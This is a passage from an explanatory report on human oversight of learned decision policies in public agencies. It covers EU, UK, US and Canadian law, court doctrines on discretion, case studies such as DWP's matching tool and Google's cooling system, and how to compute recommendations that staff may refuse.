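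### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply even when a person clearly makes the decision. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, listed in Annex III. For public agencies, the list includes systems that assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or that help to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems for dispatching emergency services and many uses in policing, asylum, border control, education and the courts. Eva, the Greek border-testing programme, is the kind of system that would probably qualify, because the list covers assessing the health risks travellers pose. Ordinary tax collection is mostly not on the list. According to the Act's preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems.

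A listed system can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate things like someone's health, finances or behaviour, are never exempt. A learned policy that uses facts about a person to choose an action will therefore rarely qualify.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Under paragraph 1, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, it must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the agency to carry out.

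Paragraph 4 contains the practical requirements, which apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to an invented case in which a benefits officer sees an on-screen recommendation to reclaim an overpayment.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the training data contained few self-employed people, and notice a sudden rise in recommendations against them |
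| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Keep checking after a long run of sound recommendations |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether the recommendation is exploratory, or only makes sense if a later step follows |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Leave the overpayment alone, or undo a reclaim |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt all pending reclaims |

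Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Clause 4(c) is probably the hardest for a learned policy to meet. An officer must know whether a recommendation is exploratory to interpret it correctly, and an ordinary case screen would not show that.

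Article 14 is mostly about what the provider must make possible. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force a week earlier and postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

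If an agency starts using a system before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that launches a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. Whether it gets that long may depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant change in design, which the omnibus does not settle.

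Agencies must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the omnibus softened this duty too, so they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. Article 22 of the GDPR also still applies in full.

### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, with four new articles. These came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer, describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An agency can now fully automate many significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old approach still applies to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. To use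 such data in a fully automated decision, an agency needs either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations that specify whether the human involvement in a given kind of case counts as meaningful.

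The UK regulator explained how it reads the phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess each decision before it takes effect, while there is still time to change it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

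The agency should also keep a record of what the reviewer did. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement.

Under these criteria, whether a tax warrant counts as an automated decision would depend on which of the four procedures described earlier the agency uses. If warrants issue on Friday unless a clerk stops them, each warrant whose notice nobody opened is an automated decision. If clerks audit a sample afterwards, every warrant is an automated decision, because the review comes too late. If clerks choose freely, or have to give reasons for departing from the advice, their involvement can be meaningful, but only if they look at every file and understand the advice.

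Under the draft guidance, officials who fix a simple rule in advance, as in New York's 300 business rules, have made that decision themselves, and the computer only applies it. An example is "no levy without a warrant". Designing a system, however, does not count as involvement in its later decisions. If the rules leave a learned policy to choose between a letter, a warrant and no action, the policy makes that decision.

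LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in UK public bodies, distinguishes human review before a decision from the human intervention that people can request afterwards. The earlier review determines whether the decision counts as automated at all, while the later intervention is a safeguard for decisions that were automated.

The guidance on automated decisions is not final. The Information Commission, which replaced the old regulator in September 2026, still described it as forthcoming that November in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

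The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A notice would probably satisfy this test even if nobody opened it, because the test requires only the opportunity to intervene.

### The United States and Canada

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the system or makes the final decision. The agency must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies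 had a year to adopt these practices or stop using the system. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies and does not give individuals a right like the one in Article 22.

The US test is similar to the reasoning in SCHUFA, because both depend on how much the output influences the decision rather than on who signs it. But in SCHUFA a court assessed how much the banks relied on the score, whereas a US agency classifies its own systems, as it did with the 32 that Brookings found were no longer flagged.

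Canada avoids much of this argument because its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, which includes systems that only make recommendations. Departments fill in a questionnaire that gives each system an impact level from I to IV, depending on how serious and how reversible its effects are. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

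*When is a decision automated?* argues that legal definitions of automated decisions miss systems that assist officials without replacing them. Canada's definition covers such systems. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, compared six countries and found that Canada and the US used AI in government to a similar extent, but that Canada placed heavier obligations on ministers. Requiring a person to make the final decision cannot by itself ensure that the person does more than confirm a recommendation.

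### Fettering and delegation

Long before data protection law, courts in Britain developed two rules about officials who have a *discretion*, meaning a legal power to choose.

An official may not *fetter* a discretion by following a fixed rule without considering the case. Officials may have a policy, as the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The company lost because the Board could keep its rule as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with a reason for an exception.

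An official also may not hand the discretion to someone the law has not authorized. Civil servants can normally act for their minister, but outsiders cannot. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it.

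A clerk who files every warrant that a policy recommends is in a similar position to the housing minister. Zerilli and colleagues think that such uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaks these rules. It could fetter the agency's discretion if the agency built the system, or improperly delegate that discretion if an outside company did. They are right to say "probably", because they found that automation bias had not become a major legal concern in any of the six countries. The clerk must still be willing to consider a fact the policy does not use, such as one in a letter from the debtor's doctor, even though a learned policy using 200 facts about each debtor is far more sensitive to the case than a £25 limit.

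These rules come from the official's power, not from the use of personal data, so they also protect a company facing an audit. The new UK safeguards may allow an agency to automate a decision under data protection law, but if a statute gives that decision to an official, the agency still needs legal authority to let a system make it.

The rule against fettering limits a recommendation by Zerilli and colleagues. Where a system clearly outperforms people at part of a task, they suggest barring staff from interfering with its output, because interference would make the results worse. That works for calculating a sum or sorting documents. But if that part of the task includes a discretion, the rule forbids barring staff from using their own judgement, unless Parliament has allowed it.

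### The medical matching tool

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Employment and Support Allowance to people whose disability or health condition limits how much they can work. Applicants describe their condition in a free-text box, and staff need to match it to an entry on the department's list. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a transparency record from February 2025, describes a tool that does this using a text-matching language model, not a learned policy. The tool turns the applicant's words into 384 numbers and finds the closest entry, and another program registers the claim with that entry's code. An agent then reviews the case, approves or corrects the code, and decides whether to award the benefit.

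An older version compared spelling and was right only 35 percent of the time. For example, it turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure". The new version was right in 87 percent of 360 test cases, and DWP reports a later monthly average of 91.4 percent. Agents using the old version had to keep checking because most matches needed correcting. The new version's higher accuracy makes it more tempting to approve every match.

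DWP writes that the tool "does not make a decision", but the next sentence describes eligibility as a decision made "by the system - with the agent overseeing". The rest of the record clearly leaves the award to the agent, so this may be careless drafting. It is less clear how much the code affects the award. A wrong match is a clerical error if the code is only a label, but if the code shapes what evidence the agent looks for, the reasoning in SCHUFA becomes relevant. UK courts do not have to follow that judgment, which came after the UK left the EU. How the rules on fettering and delegation apply also depends on the code's effect, since an agent who judges the medical evidence independently has not given away the discretion by accepting a wrong label.

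As described, the agent's review meets most of the regulator's draft criteria. The agent reviews every case before the award, has the application and medical evidence at hand, and can correct the code. Yet DWP lists a risk that the review "is not meaningful". It responds by training staff not to "simply accept" the result and by putting a task on their screen to check the code. Computer Weekly treats the tool as an example of departments using nominal human input to get around the rules on automated decisions. That goes further than the evidence, because DWP has identified a risk but has not found that agents are accepting results without meaningful review.

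But DWP has published little to show that they are not. It planned to have staff check a sample of live matches after launch, but the record lists this as "still outstanding" because operations seemed content with the tool's accuracy. DWP also writes in the record that accuracy is constantly reviewed. DWP does not report how often agents change a code. With 8.6 percent of matches wrong, agents who caught every error would change about 86 codes per thousand. If they changed only five, at least 81 wrong codes would get through.

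A low figure could cause DWP more legal trouble than it would cause most agencies. The tool processes health data, so if the code effectively decided the claim without meaningful review by agents, the UK's more permissive rule for automated decisions would not be enough. DWP would need explicit consent from each claimant, or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest.

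## Choosing between recommendation and autonomous decision

When the law allows an agency to automate decisions, the agency still has to decide whether to do so. It makes more sense to decide separately for each type of action than once for the whole system. For example, a tax office's system may recommend both reminder letters and wage deductions, and a clerk's approval may be worth requiring only for the deductions.

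### Five questions

An agency can ask these questions about each type of action, in this order:

1. Does the law require a person to decide? If so, staff must decide. The other questions then only show what information and time they need to do it properly.
2. How much harm does a wrong action do, and can the agency undo it? Small, reversible errors speak for letting the policy act and auditing a sample afterwards. Grave or permanent ones justify paying for a check beforehand, if the check works.
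3. Do staff have relevant information that the policy does not use? If they do, that speaks for a recommendation.
4. Can staff judge the recommendation in the time they have? If not, the agency needs more staff or fewer recommendations.
5. Will the outcome show who was right? If it will, the agency can compare staff with the policy and change the arrangement later. If it won't, nobody can show that the policy is safe to run alone, and a grave action should stay with staff.

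Human review adds delay without protection when a clerk sees only the facts the policy used and has 30 seconds for each case. If the clerk agrees, the same action happens later. An override rests on a quicker look at the same facts, and may have little to do with whether the recommendation was wrong. If so, when 95 of every 100 recommendations are right, about 95 of every 100 overrides will replace a right action. Anyone who sees the clerk's signature on the file may also believe in a check that never happened. A hurried clerk might still notice an obvious error, such as a levy on someone who died last month, but a written rule could catch that in every case.

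When an action has serious consequences and staff lack the time to review it or know nothing beyond what the policy already uses, the action isn't made safe by requiring a clerk's approval or by letting the policy act alone. The agency can get staff the missing facts, for example by inviting a debtor to respond before a decision is made. It can also reduce the number of cases staff review, or remove the action from the policy's options.

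### Two experiments in Senegal

Whether staff have something to add depends on the task. Experiments with Senegal's tax administration had opposite results for two tasks. One tested algorithms that predict property values, and the other tested a risk score. Neither involved a learned policy.

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar to one of two ways of valuing property for tax. In half of them, officials valued each building by their own judgement. In the rest, an algorithm used satellite images and the features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also calculated what a second algorithm would have produced without any input from officials, and compared all three methods with professional assessors' values for 2,289 properties. The algorithm that used the officials' records cut the gap between taxed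 value and market value by 45 percent, and the one that did not use them cut it by 56 percent. Officials had entered some features wrongly, so even this small role made the results worse. The officials did not review the algorithm's valuations, so the trial did not test overrides.

In the other experiment, inspectors chose half of the year's tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits detected 47 percent less evasion than the inspectors' audits, and that the administration was 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. A machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the inspectors' advantage was not just due to the algorithm's crude formula.

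Knebelmann and colleagues point to two differences. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, and the designers of the audit score had no measurements of evasion to fit it to. In Dakar, the field officials knew little about property prices, while the algorithms were trained on 4,916 professional valuations. An agency can check its staff's expertise and its outcome data before it builds anything.

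The better choice can also vary within one task. Officials in Dakar were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, so Knebelmann and colleagues suggest having officials value those properties if the government wants to avoid overtaxing them. But the tax office doesn't know which properties are cheapest until someone has valued them. If it sorts them by the algorithm's own estimates, officials will never see a cheap house that the algorithm badly overvalues.

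### What each side gets right

A frozen policy with no random element treats identical cases identically. Staff often don't. In Dakar, which official did the valuing explained 34 percent of the variation in the gap between taxed and market value. Officials also valued a house in a photograph 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. A policy can act faster too. (Exploration gives up some of the consistency, since two identical cases may then get different treatment on purpose.)

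Letting staff override recommendations can bring the inconsistency back. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm's predictions. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges varied in how often they followed bail recommendations. As a result, recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score. This could happen even if no judge treated the two groups differently, if the judges who were most likely to follow lenient recommendations also saw more white defendants.

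An autonomous policy also makes its mistakes consistently, so a fault affects every case of the same kind until somebody notices, whereas a clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's cases. Henderson and colleagues warn that automation at scale can magnify small errors, although they also think a formal system is easier to examine and correct than informal habits. The other 10 percent of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events. An agency that removed every judge's override would lose these better decisions. It could let only the best reviewers override, but it would need many decisions from each one to tell skill from luck.

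One reason to leave the decision to staff is that they can consider information missing from the data. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, gives the example of impressions from meeting someone in person, and points out that a model usually estimates one outcome when an agency has several goals. Staff can also respond to an unusual circumstance that nobody thought to record. The person affected can argue with them before the harm occurs, and *AllotNet*, a 2026 proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, describes such a person as "a human one can ask 'why?'".

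Staff do not always use their freedom that way. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a city department that gave its restaurant inspectors lists from two predictive algorithms. An earlier draft with the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the algorithms picked restaurants with over 50 percent more violations than the inspectors' own choices, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. The researchers found little sign that the inspectors' choices served other goals by saving travel, catching up on overdue inspections or finding more serious violations. A general dislike of algorithms is also an unlikely explanation, because the department had not told inspectors that an algorithm made the lists.

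An agency could also automate the decision and let people appeal. The public may accept this more readily than officials expect. In a survey exercise in Dakar, taxpayers were about as willing to pay a hypothetical bill whether or not an algorithm had set the value. But an appeal happens only if the person makes one, and usually after the harm is done. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argues that individuals should not bear the burden of spotting and challenging a faulty system. This objection is much stronger when an error means a deduction from wages than when it means an unnecessary letter.

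### A swab and a wage deduction

The table applies the five questions to two actions from earlier examples: choosing a traveller for a COVID-19 test and taking part of a debtor's wages.

| Question | Testing a traveller | Deducting a debtor's wages |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person decide? | Probably not, if a law authorizes the selection | Often, because a statute may give the choice to an official |
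| How grave and reversible is an error? | An unneeded swab is minor; a missed infection can spread | The office can refund the money but cannot undo an eviction |
| Do staff know more? | Rarely | Often: an illness, a disputed bill, a new promise to pay |
| Do they have time? | No; Eva had five minutes to send out its choices | Usually; a few days' delay costs the office little |
| Will the outcome show who was right? | Mostly, within two days, for the travellers it tests | Partly; the office sees the money but not the harm |

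Missing an infected traveller could be worse than most clerical errors, but border officers usually have no better way than the system to find the infection, so this risk is not a reason to have them check its decisions. Because the number of tests is fixed, an officer who adds a test for one traveller takes it from another. Better estimates and some exploratory testing protect the public more than an officer's approval would.

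For the wage deduction, nearly every answer favours a recommendation. The arrangement must also leave wages alone if the clerk does nothing.

One system can carry out some actions itself and only recommend others. The agency labels each type of action as automatic or needing review, and the software checks the label after the policy chooses an action. If a debt-collection policy chooses a letter, the software sends it. If the policy chooses a wage deduction, the software puts the case and the evidence in a clerk's queue, and nothing happens until the clerk decides. Eva, Greece's system for targeting COVID-19 tests at its borders, worked in roughly this way. It chose which travellers to test by itself but only suggested which countries to put on the grey list.

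Agencies should classify an action as a recommendation or an autonomous decision by its effect on the person, not by how much work it takes staff. A warrant takes staff only seconds, but it can damage someone's credit. *AllotNet* (2026) uses effect as the test, so its system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. But if the aid runs out halfway down the queue, the system has in effect rejected everyone below that point.

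### Introducing a policy in stages

An agency can leave some of these questions open at launch. Henderson and colleagues recommend introducing such algorithms gradually, after a cost-benefit analysis and robust stress tests. A rollout in three stages would suit most agencies.

In *silent running*, the policy produces recommendations that staff never see, while they work as before. The agency can find out how often the policy would break a rule, how many cases it would send to each office, and where it disagrees with staff. It cannot find out what would have happened if staff had acted differently. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in training a policy to run the cooling plant of large buildings. The old controller had followed fixed rules and so had seldom varied its settings. Models trained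 on its records could often predict energy use well without using the settings, so they were little help in choosing between them.

In the *recommendation* stage, staff see the proposed action, decide, and record why they depart from it. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognize a situation that broke their rules but struggled to list the rules in advance. The team ended up with 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings, and the limits on settings sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action. Clerks will probably have the same difficulty listing their rules, and the reasons they record for overrides can reveal unwritten rules for use in later stages.

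In *limited autonomy*, the policy carries out some actions itself within narrow bounds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests keeping case-by-case approval above a set value and for vulnerable people. For example, a tax office could let the policy send letters on debts under $2,000 and keep clerk approval for everything else. Before moving an action to this stage, the agency needs evidence that overrides of that action rarely improve the result, not only a high adherence level.

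### Google's cooling system

The move from recommendation to control is well documented at Google, where the learned policy managed equipment, not people. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from sensor records to predict a data centre's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out recommendations that would exceed operating limits. Engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind switched the recommendations on and off in a live data centre, and cooling used 40 percent less energy with them on.

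At that stage, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment. But the recommendations took too much effort to implement, and the operators asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

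By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, chose the settings and sent them to the data centre. Operators no longer approved each action. They had written safety limits, which the system checked before sending any settings, and the data centre's local control system then checked the settings against its own limits. The system also discarded low-confidence actions. If the system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could return to the old rules at any time.

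Google also narrowed the range of conditions in which the system could look for savings, accepting smaller gains at first in return for safety. The improvement over past performance grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. The earlier 40 percent figure does not show that advice worked better than control, because it comes from a live test of cooling energy, while the later figures measure energy per unit of cooling over the previous twelve months, under tighter limits.

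Google's data-centre system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as an example without a public first-hand source, because it might have used predictive control, a different technique. But Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, write that their core reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is fairly good evidence that the system did use reinforcement learning.

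The operators complained about the effort of carrying out recommendations, not about their own judgement. Neither of DeepMind's accounts reports how often they rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to, so the example is weak evidence that their review was useless. It is better evidence about which actions are suitable for autonomous decision. A bad cooling setting shows up on a meter and the system can change it five minutes later, whereas a wrong wage deduction may go unnoticed until the debtor complains.

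### When to go back

An agency should write down the conditions for returning to an earlier stage before it leaves that stage, while nobody yet has a reason to defend the new arrangement. For a policy that sends tax letters, it could withdraw autonomy if:

- the policy takes an action that a rule forbids
- the error rate in a random sample of cases, or the share of complaints that staff uphold, passes a fixed limit
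- the cases change sharply, as they might after a new tax law or a recession
- the agency retrains the policy or wants to use it for something else.

The last condition resembles Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposal that agencies should need new authorization before repurposing a system. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also proposes sunset clauses for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, so that permission to use them expires unless those who want to continue justify renewing it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues likewise mention periodic re-approval as a way to deal with models whose accuracy declines as conditions change.

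An agency can also go back from autonomous decisions only if its earlier method still works. Google kept its old rules in working order. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their policy and the old controller, which kept the old controller in use and let them compare the two. A tax office could similarly leave a random tenth of cases to clerks. Otherwise, after a few years of autonomy, it may have no clerks who remember how to choose between a letter and a phone call.

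## Computing recommendations that staff may refuse

When an agency uses a learned policy only to advise staff, it can be a mistake to show them the same actions the policy would carry out by itself, though an agency would normally do so. The policy chooses each step assuming that somebody will also take the later ones, so staff who follow only part of the plan may get a worse result than if they had never seen it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows how to choose recommendations when staff will refuse some of them. Most research on this problem uses mathematics, simulations and online games, so it gives better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in a public office.

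### Half of a new procedure

Suppose that when small businesses fall behind on their taxes, a tax office has always put them on an instalment plan and sent a formal demand a month later, which keeps them paying. The office now also has a settlement scheme, which brings in a small deposit at the start. Sending a demand under this scheme cancels the settlement, and the business stops paying. Clerks know the old procedure well and tend to send the demand out of habit.

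A learned policy recommends the settlement and then no demand. It also recommends no demand for a business on an instalment plan, which is wrong because the plan lapses without one. This error would do no harm if staff followed every recommendation, because no business would then be on an instalment plan.

The story is invented, but the numbers come from a five-state example by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. The deposit is 0.1 and arrives after one month. A business that keeps paying brings in 1 a month from the second month on. With a discount factor of 0.5, the deposit is worth 0.05 today and the payments are worth 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which sums to 0.50. The table shows the return for each combination of steps.

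| | Demand sent (staff's habit) | No demand (the policy's advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Instalment plan (staff's habit) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Settlement (the policy's advice) | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The baseline policy earns 0.50 and full adherence earns 0.55. If staff follow each recommendation with probability θ, independently at each step, the average return is

(1 − θ)² × 0.50 + θ(1 − θ) × 0.05 + θ² × 0.55 = 0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

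At 80 percent adherence, 64 percent of cases follow the policy throughout and 4 percent follow the old procedure throughout. The other 32 percent get half of each and return almost nothing. The average return is 0.38, about a quarter less than the 0.50 the office averaged before it had a policy. The return exceeds 0.50 only when adherence, θ, is above 0.95. It is lowest, at about 0.27, when adherence is just under one half.

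The wrong advice about instalment plans causes part of this loss. If the policy recommended a demand for those businesses, the return would be 0.50 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.90). That is 0.46 at 80 percent adherence, and the policy would beat the old procedure once adherence passed 90 percent rather than 95 percent. An office should therefore check a policy's advice in the situations that refusals lead to. Some of these are situations the policy would never reach by itself, so a simulation in which it acts alone will not expose errors in them.

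Partial adherence can also earn more than either the old procedure or the recommended policy. Suppose businesses in the mixed cases pay 2 a month instead of nothing. The old procedure still earns 0.50 and the recommended policy still earns 0.55, but when staff follow a fraction θ of the recommendations, the average return is 0.50 + θ(1.05 − θ). It peaks at about 0.78 when they follow a little over half.

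An office that deliberately combined the settlement with a demand would earn 1.05, so this is a weak argument for leaving things to chance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that, in their model, a mixture of two policies can beat both only if neither was the best available. If an agency finds that partial adherence beats full adherence, it should look for the flaw in the policy.

### Planning for refusals

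The model behind these numbers describes what the office does as a weighted average of advice and habit:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The task is to find the recommended policy that gives the effective policy the highest return. This looks harder than an ordinary decision process, since each recommendation now has two possible consequences. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that it reduces to an ordinary one. For every state s and action a, the program replaces the chances of each next state and the immediate reward with averages:

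P′(next state | s, a) = θ P(next state | s, a) + (1 − θ) P(next state | s, habit)

r′(s, a) = θ r(s, a) + (1 − θ) r(s, habit)

In the new process, the action "settle" means recommending a settlement, which staff adopt with probability θ; otherwise, they do what they usually do. Standard methods can solve this process. The best recommendations need no randomness and depend only on the current state, so the output is still one recommended action per state.

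For the tax office, the calculation starts with the final state and works backwards. A business that has started to pay is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. A business on an instalment plan is a month away from that, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 if the policy recommends the demand that staff would send anyway. A business in the settlement scheme is worth 0.1 + θ × 0.5 × 2, or 0.1 + θ, because staff will cancel the settlement with probability 1 − θ. The office should recommend the settlement only if 0.1 + θ is greater than 1. At 80 percent adherence, the settlement is worth 0.9, so the office should recommend the old instalment plan.

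Unlike ordinary advice, advice computed in this way is guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline, since the program can always recommend what staff already do. Its return also never falls as adherence rises. The advice changes only at certain values of θ, so a small error in estimating θ often makes no difference. Close to full adherence, it is the same as the advice that ignores refusals.

An office that knows only a range for θ should plan for the lowest value in it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this gives the best worst-case result, even if staff choose the most damaging times to refuse, as long as adherence stays within the range. However, this approach can be too cautious. If true adherence is 99 percent but the tax office plans for 85 percent, it will stick with the instalment plan and miss a gain of nearly 0.05 per case.

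### How much an agency can lose

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any sum of money, there is a decision process in which ignoring refusals loses more than that sum compared with the baseline. The proof uses the same five states and lets the discount factor approach 1. With a factor of 0.95, which is more realistic for monthly decisions, the old procedure earns 18.05 and the policy at 80 percent adherence earns 12.35. The policy would need more than 99.7 percent adherence to match the old procedure.

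The loss in this proof grows without limit partly because the total at stake does too. In this example, the loss is never more than half of what the office earned before. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations give a better idea of what might be typical, although their numbers are also stylized. The simulations measured how much an office would lose by giving the advice designed for full adherence instead of the best advice for its actual adherence level.

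In one simulation, the policy recommends when to repair a machine that wears out, a simpler version of the decision a city faces with its bridges. If staff never repair the machine on their own initiative, a policy that ignores refusals loses up to 13 percent of the return, though it loses nothing once adherence reaches 88 percent. If staff already repair the machine when it breaks, it loses at most 4 percent.

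In the other example, the policy recommends a drug dose for a patient whose health may worsen. The greatest loss is 6.5 percent if staff who refuse the recommendation always give a low dose, 1 percent if they always give a medium dose, and close to zero if they always give a high one. So the loss depends heavily on what staff do when they refuse, and an agency cannot tell from the adherence level alone whether there is a problem.

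Thresholds like 88 or 95 percent are demanding. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode 71 percent of a tool's recommendations. The overrides reduced profits by nearly 6 percent on average but raised them for newer products, where the tool had little sales history to learn from.

### Which refusals matter

Staff don't follow every recommendation equally often, and the model can use a separate θ for each state. In the tax office, let θ₁ be the chance that a clerk accepts the settlement and θ₂ the chance that a clerk then leaves out the demand. With sound advice about instalment plans, the return is

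0.50 + θ₁ × (0.05 − 0.5 × (1 − θ₂))

The settlement is worthwhile only if θ₂ is above 0.9, whatever θ₁ is. If clerks often send the demand by mistake, persuading more of them to offer settlements makes things worse. The office should first train them in the second step, or have the software block a demand while a settlement is running. With the block in place, every settlement that clerks agree to offer is a gain, even if they accept only one in ten recommendations.

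When actions change later states, the chance that staff will refuse can change which recommendation is best. When an action affects only the case at hand, as in a simple bandit problem, and staff are equally likely to follow any recommendation, the best action is also the best recommendation. Refusals then reduce the benefit without changing the advice. The problem is therefore smaller for an agency that picks restaurants to inspect than for one that plans a debtor's next six months.

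Even a single decision becomes harder if staff follow some recommendations more readily than others. Suppose a levy would bring in $100 more than the clerk's usual choice and a payment plan would bring in $60 more, but clerks accept only 30 percent of recommended levies and 80 percent of recommended plans. Recommending the levy gains $30 on average and recommending the plan gains $48, so the plan is the better recommendation even though the levy would bring in more if accepted.

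A warehouse experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite, used a rough version of this idea. An algorithm recommended a box for each order, but it did not account for items that fold or compress, and packers often chose a different box. The researchers predicted which recommendations packers were more likely than not to override, and changed them. Overrides fell by 19 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. Some of the packers' earlier overrides had been right, so some of the changes may have corrected the algorithm rather than adapted it to staff.

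Public agencies have reason to be cautious about adjusting recommendations to what staff will accept. If the system recommends a payment plan because clerks usually refuse levies, a clerk who would have accepted the levy never learns that the policy rated it higher. The adherence level also rises, but only because the system has stopped proposing what staff reject. The agency should therefore record both the action the policy rates best and the one the system recommends. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether staff agree with the policy or the system has adapted to their preferences.

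### Learning how staff respond

To compute recommendations that staff may refuse, an agency has to estimate adherence from its records. Adherence is how often staff follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have done something else. Dividing the number of times staff took the recommended action by the number of recommendations overstates adherence, because staff would sometimes have taken that action anyway. Suppose that in 60 of 100 cases the recommendation matches what the clerk would have done, and in the other 40, clerks switch to the recommended action 10 times. Clerks took the recommended action in 70 percent of all cases, but adherence is only 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. An agency can estimate what staff would have done on their own from cases in which they saw no recommendation, ideally cases it picked at random.

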